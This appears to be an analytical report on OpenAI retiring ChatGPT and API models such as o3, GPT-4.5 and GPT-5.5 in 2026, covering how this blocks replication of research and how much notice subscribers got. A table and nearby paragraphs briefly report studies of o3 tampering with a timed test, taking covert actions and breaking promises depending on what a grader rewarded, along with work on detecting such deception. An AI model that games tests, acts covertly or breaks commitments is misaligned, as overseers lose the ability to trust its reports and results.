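By mid-January 2027, outsiders won't be able to repeat any of these experiments in full through the standard API. Three of the four papers date from 2026. Four studies of ChatGPT's older models aren't a fair sample of AI research, and the share that can't be repeated would be lower among papers that use models with published weights. But the four show how little time there can be to check a result. When Jones and Bergen's paper appeared in a journal in May 2026, GPT-4.5 had been out of the API for ten months. GPT-5, which they used in its place for the 15-minute test, shuts down on the same day as o3.

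The model's withdrawal does much less damage to Wu's study than to studies of the model itself, because Wu studied people's posts and used the model only to sort them. Other researchers can classify the same posts with a newer model or by hand and see whether the conclusions hold.

The shutdown also limits new comparisons. o3's best-known FrontierMath scores, for example, predate Epoch AI's corrections to the test. Anyone who wants to test o3 on the corrected version through OpenAI's API has to do so by 11 December. Once every host has withdrawn o3, new benchmarks won't be able to include it unless OpenAI runs them or gives someone access.

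An error message makes it obvious that a model is gone. Google planned instead to redirect calls for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December, according to Digital Matters. Redirecting keeps businesses' programs running but is worse for research, because someone could rerun an old experiment under the old model name without noticing that a different model had answered.

### Results that outsiders could never rerun

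The December shutdown isn't to blame for every o3 result that outsiders can't check, since many of the best-known ones came from versions that OpenAI never sold:

| Result | Version of o3 | Available in the API before the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI | December 2024 preview | No |
| 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI | Public o3 | Yes |
| Tampering with a timed test in 5 of 24 attempts | Version from before the release | No |
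| Covert actions reduced from 13% to 0.4% | o3 and a specially trained copy | The copy was not |
| Promises broken in 87% or 9% of trials, depending on what the grader rewarded | Late training checkpoint, trained further on invented documents | No |

Removing the public o3 also takes away an indirect way for outsiders to check some of the other results. Until then, a researcher who doubted METR's report that o3 tampers with timers could give the released model a similar task. Finding the same behavior would make the report more believable, but not finding it wouldn't refute the report, because OpenAI might have changed the model before release.

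For anyone else to repeat the study of the training checkpoints, OpenAI would have to share the checkpoints or let a second outside group work with them under the same conditions. Keeping the public o3 in the API permanently would not have been enough.

### Saving answers before the shutdown

The cheapest remedy is to save a model's answers while it is still available. At o3's prices, running 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each costs about $500 if the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each time. Collecting ten answers per prompt, to record how much they vary, would cost about $5,000, which a university department could afford. To be useful, the archive would have to include the snapshot's name, the full prompts, the reasoning effort, any tools the model could use, and every answer.

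Researchers could then check whether the original team had scored the answers correctly, or look for patterns nobody had thought of at the time, but they couldn't ask o3 new questions. If a critic suspects that o3 broke its promise only because of one ambiguous word in the prompt, researchers can check this only if the archive includes a run with a different word. The archive would also have to be public for everyone to use it, and the prompts may then end up in later models' training data, which would spoil them as a test of those models.

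### Using models with published weights

Researchers can keep using a model with published weights after its developer retires it. Jones and Bergen, for example, had to leave GPT-4.5 out of their longer Turing test but could still include Llama, whose weights Meta has published.

Researchers can repeat and vary an experiment on a model whose weights are published, although different hardware and software can change the model's output slightly. For general questions, such as whether a new way of detecting deception works at all, they should probably start with such a model. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on gpt-oss-120b before drawing conclusions about o3, and other groups can repeat that part of their study.

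Testing a different model with published weights won't tell researchers how o3, which many people used at work, behaved. A rule that serious research may use only published weights would therefore leave the study of the most widely used systems mainly to the companies that sell them.

### Giving researchers access to retired models

Access to the retired model would solve more of the problem than either other remedy. OpenAI's dedicated capacity shows it is willing to run some models after their shutdown dates, at least for paying customers. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which developers can still apply to use.

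Cost needn't prevent OpenAI from running o3 periodically for researchers. OpenAI hasn't said how many GPUs the model needs. If one copy fits on a server with eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, running it all year would cost about $210,000. Running it for two days every quarter would cost about $4,600 a year, plus the staff time to set it up. Unlike most customers, researchers can save up their experiments for the next session.

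The harder question is who decides which researchers get access to o3. If OpenAI approved each project, it could reject those most likely to embarrass it, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had. An independent body could choose the projects instead, and OpenAI could agree in advance to have no say over what the researchers publish. OpenAI would also have to serve the original snapshot, `o3-2025-04-16`, with the same settings as before, or the results wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones.

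## The retirement of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, October to December 2026

The models that replaced GPT-4.5 and o3 in ChatGPT did not last long. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 on 14 October 2026, 49 days after o3's removal date. It plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol, the next main model for paying users, from ordinary chats on 23 December. A subscriber whose GPT-4.5 conversations moved to GPT-5.5 in June could use that model for 110 days. If they then chose GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two successors OpenAI suggested, they could expect to use it for another 70 days.

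### How much warning GPT-5.5's users had

OpenAI announced about four weeks ahead that it would retire GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported the date on the Russian technology site iXBT early on 17 September, 27 days before the retirement. But the announcement was easy to miss. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for September and October don't mention the retirement. Its separate log of model changes, as copied by Releasebot, has only a two-sentence entry dated 14 October, so a subscriber who relied on those pages would have found out on the day.

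The retirement covered ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work (for longer tasks such as preparing documents) and Codex on every plan. Business customers had received extra time with GPT-4o, but got none this time. Jin expected ordinary users to move to another model automatically, but Codex users had to check their workspace settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts for GPT-5.5's name. Developers who used GPT-5.5 through the API could keep using it.

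凤凰网's *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5") complained that users had no transition period and no legacy option. The first complaint is overstated, since the article appeared ten days before the removal. The second is fairer, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4.5 and o3 as legacy models for most of a year after replacing them but did nothing similar for GPT-5.5.

The article also argued that newer models write more reasoning before they answer, so forcing customers to switch can raise their costs. This matters less to people on a flat subscription, unless they reach their usage limit, and API customers could keep the old model. Codex users had the most reason to worry because their work counts against an allowance.

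OpenAI moved many ChatGPT users off GPT-5.5 well before October. In August, its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would become the default for users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Some paying users had already lost GPT-5.5's reasoning version. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained that a setting they used had changed models without a warning they had seen. They wrote that any email would have gone to their promotions folder, and "I kind of feel robbed." A reply explained that GPT-5.5 Instant was still the default for quick answers, but that GPT-5.6 Sol now handled the Medium, High and Extra High reasoning settings.

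### GPT-5.6 and the reaction to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's notice about GPT-5.6 is dated 23 November and gives 23 December as a target, which leaves room for a delay. It covers Sol in ordinary chats, and both Sol and the smaller Terra in Work and Codex. There are several exceptions:

- GPT-5.6 Luna will stay in Work and Codex.
- Sol will remain available through Daybreak Blue, a group of models that OpenAI also supplies to its code-scanning service.
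- Business workspaces that require their requests to run in the United Arab Emirates will keep Terra for now.

The last exception has a likely technical explanation, because the newer GPT-6.1 Terra can't yet run there.

In May, OpenAI had said it was retiring models with limited usage. It gave no such reason for GPT-5.6, and probably couldn't have, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the main chat model for paying users until GPT-6 arrived on 7 October. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, called it a popular chat model. This retirement looks more like routine replacement than the earlier ones, which removed models that few people still chose.

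Users got the successor at almost the same time as the notice. On 24 November, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat that was better at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. Blake reported the same day that fans of GPT-5.6 considered the new model inferior, and quoted the reaction "this is painful".

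These complaints are better evidence of attachment than of GPT-6.2's quality. The rollout had barely started, so most critics can have tried the model for only a day or so. In August 2025, a fault that OpenAI soon fixed had distorted some of the first verdicts on GPT-5. But the improvements Levytam lists don't refute the complaints, because someone who liked talking to GPT-5.6 could enjoy talking to GPT-6.2 less even if it reads charts and searches the web better.

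### Custom GPTs and voice

In the autumn, OpenAI began replacing custom GPTs with plugins, another change for businesses that had already moved their custom GPTs off GPT-4o in April. On 26 October it stopped most of the affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new custom GPTs, according to *ملاحظات الإصدار*, the Arabic edition of its release notes. Employees can still edit an existing custom GPT until its retirement date, but the original becomes read-only once they convert it to a plugin. A company that wants to adjust the GPT's instructions for a newer model and then compare the two versions should finish editing before it converts.

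ChatGPT voice users had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 9 September OpenAI dropped the Instant, Medium and High levels for voice and let users choose GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. Those who picked GPT-5.6 will presumably have to choose again in December.

### Notice periods and service lives

The table lists the main removals from August 2025 to December 2026. The dates are for individual subscribers, since business customers sometimes kept access longer. Time in service runs from a model's release to its removal.

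| Model | Available | Notice | Removed | Days of notice | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | 13 May 2024 | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 451 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Probably 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | Probably 93 | 190 |
| GPT-4o (final removal) | 13 May 2024 | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 | 641 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Probably 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | Probably 90 | 119 |
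| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Probably 5 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 (reported) | Probably 99 | 183 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 29 | 484 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | 5 May 2026 | About 5 August 2026 (planned) | 92 | 155 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 (planned) | 90 | 497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | At least 27 | 174 |
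| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 | 167 |

The dates marked "probably" are based on the three-month gap between a successor's release and the older model's retirement. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking would stay for three months as a legacy option, until 5 June. This suggests that OpenAI announced the retirement on 5 March, the day it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also retired GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about three months after releasing their successors, so it probably announced those retirements on the successors' release dates.

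GPT-5.2's removal date is less certain. Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown*, put it at 12 June and wrote that OpenAI gave no notice. OpenAI's log of model changes has no entry for the removal. Most likely, OpenAI removed the model a week after the announced date without a reminder. Users who had read the earlier announcement had known the planned date for weeks, but someone who still saw GPT-5.2 in the menu on 6 June could reasonably have thought the plan had changed.

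In 2025, OpenAI was already replacing some models within six months, and it has since stopped keeping others much longer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 each lasted well over a year, and no later model in the table lasted 200 days. But GPT-4.5 and o3 lasted that long only because OpenAI restored them after users protested. When it first removed them in August 2025, GPT-4.5 had been available for 161 days and o3 for 113, close to the range for the later models. Of the three, only GPT-4o had been in service for more than a year by then. Models from GPT-5 onward have lasted about 165 days on average, with no clear trend.

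OpenAI's notice periods became more regular during 2026, but also shorter. After GPT-4o's 15 days in February, every model in the table got at least 27. Until May, OpenAI usually gave about three months. o3's 90 days were three times GPT-4.5's 30, but they matched what OpenAI had been giving its GPT-5 models. o3's was also the last notice of that length in the table, and notice of about a month, like GPT-4.5's, has since become normal.

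How long OpenAI keeps an old model after releasing its successor has changed much less. GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for 97 days after GPT-5.6 Sol arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol is due to leave Work and Codex 92 days after GPT-6 Sol arrived there, and to leave ordinary chats 77 days after GPT-6 arrived in them. These periods are close to the three months OpenAI allowed in the spring, but in the spring it told users the end date near the start of the period, while in the autumn it waited until about a month before the end.

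If OpenAI already plans to keep each model for around three months, it could announce a model's retirement date when it releases the successor, without using more computing. It may prefer to wait until it knows the successor works well, and its use of "targeting" suggests it wants some flexibility. A provisional date would still be more useful to subscribers than none. In September, for example, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex users who had to leave GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Sol became available in Codex on 22 September, three weeks before the deadline, so users who had immediately followed the advice faced another move in December, which they could have avoided by waiting a few days.

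Anthropic's published terms require at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is more than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic wrote its retirement schedule mainly for developers, and OpenAI also promises developers more notice than subscribers. Google plans to redirect requests for old Gemini models, much as ChatGPT continues old conversations with a different model, but neither practice helps users judge the replacement in advance.

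### How much the successors differ

For most people, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 was probably a smaller change than losing GPT-4.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol was built for much the same work as GPT-5.5 Thinking, while GPT-4.5 had no close equivalent. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model changed, however. If The Next Web's headline is right that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, then GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had different base models, even though their names suggest a minor update.

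GPT-5.2 also changed considerably while it was in ChatGPT. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its Standard and Light settings. It also mistakenly reduced the Extended setting, which people choose for their hardest questions, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's tone on 22 January and again on 10 February. Subscribers who stayed with GPT-5.2 to avoid disruption therefore got several changes within a month. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, so the model people mourned in November differed slightly from the July original.

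OpenAI warns that thinking time is not comparable between models, because it tunes each one separately. The amount of reasoning at ShaggyBeats's Medium setting may therefore have changed when GPT-5.6 Sol took over that setting, even though the label stayed the same.

This makes it harder to object to a removal simply because the old model was familiar. But people still have to test even a good successor. Suppose someone relies on 20 saved prompts, and each has a 5% chance of needing repair after a switch. The chance that at least one needs repair is

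`1 − 0.95^20`

or about 64%. The user has to check all 20 to find out which, however similar the two models are. A GPT-4.5 user who moved to GPT-5.5 in June, to GPT-5.6 Sol in October and to GPT-6.2 in December would have to do this three times in 180 days.

Subscribers can best avoid repeated forced switches by moving each time to the newest suitable model rather than the one that feels most like the old one. A subscriber leaving GPT-5.5 in October could have avoided the removal of GPT-5.6 Sol by going straight to GPT-6, which had been available in ordinary chats for a week. But GPT-6.2 began to arrive less than seven weeks later.
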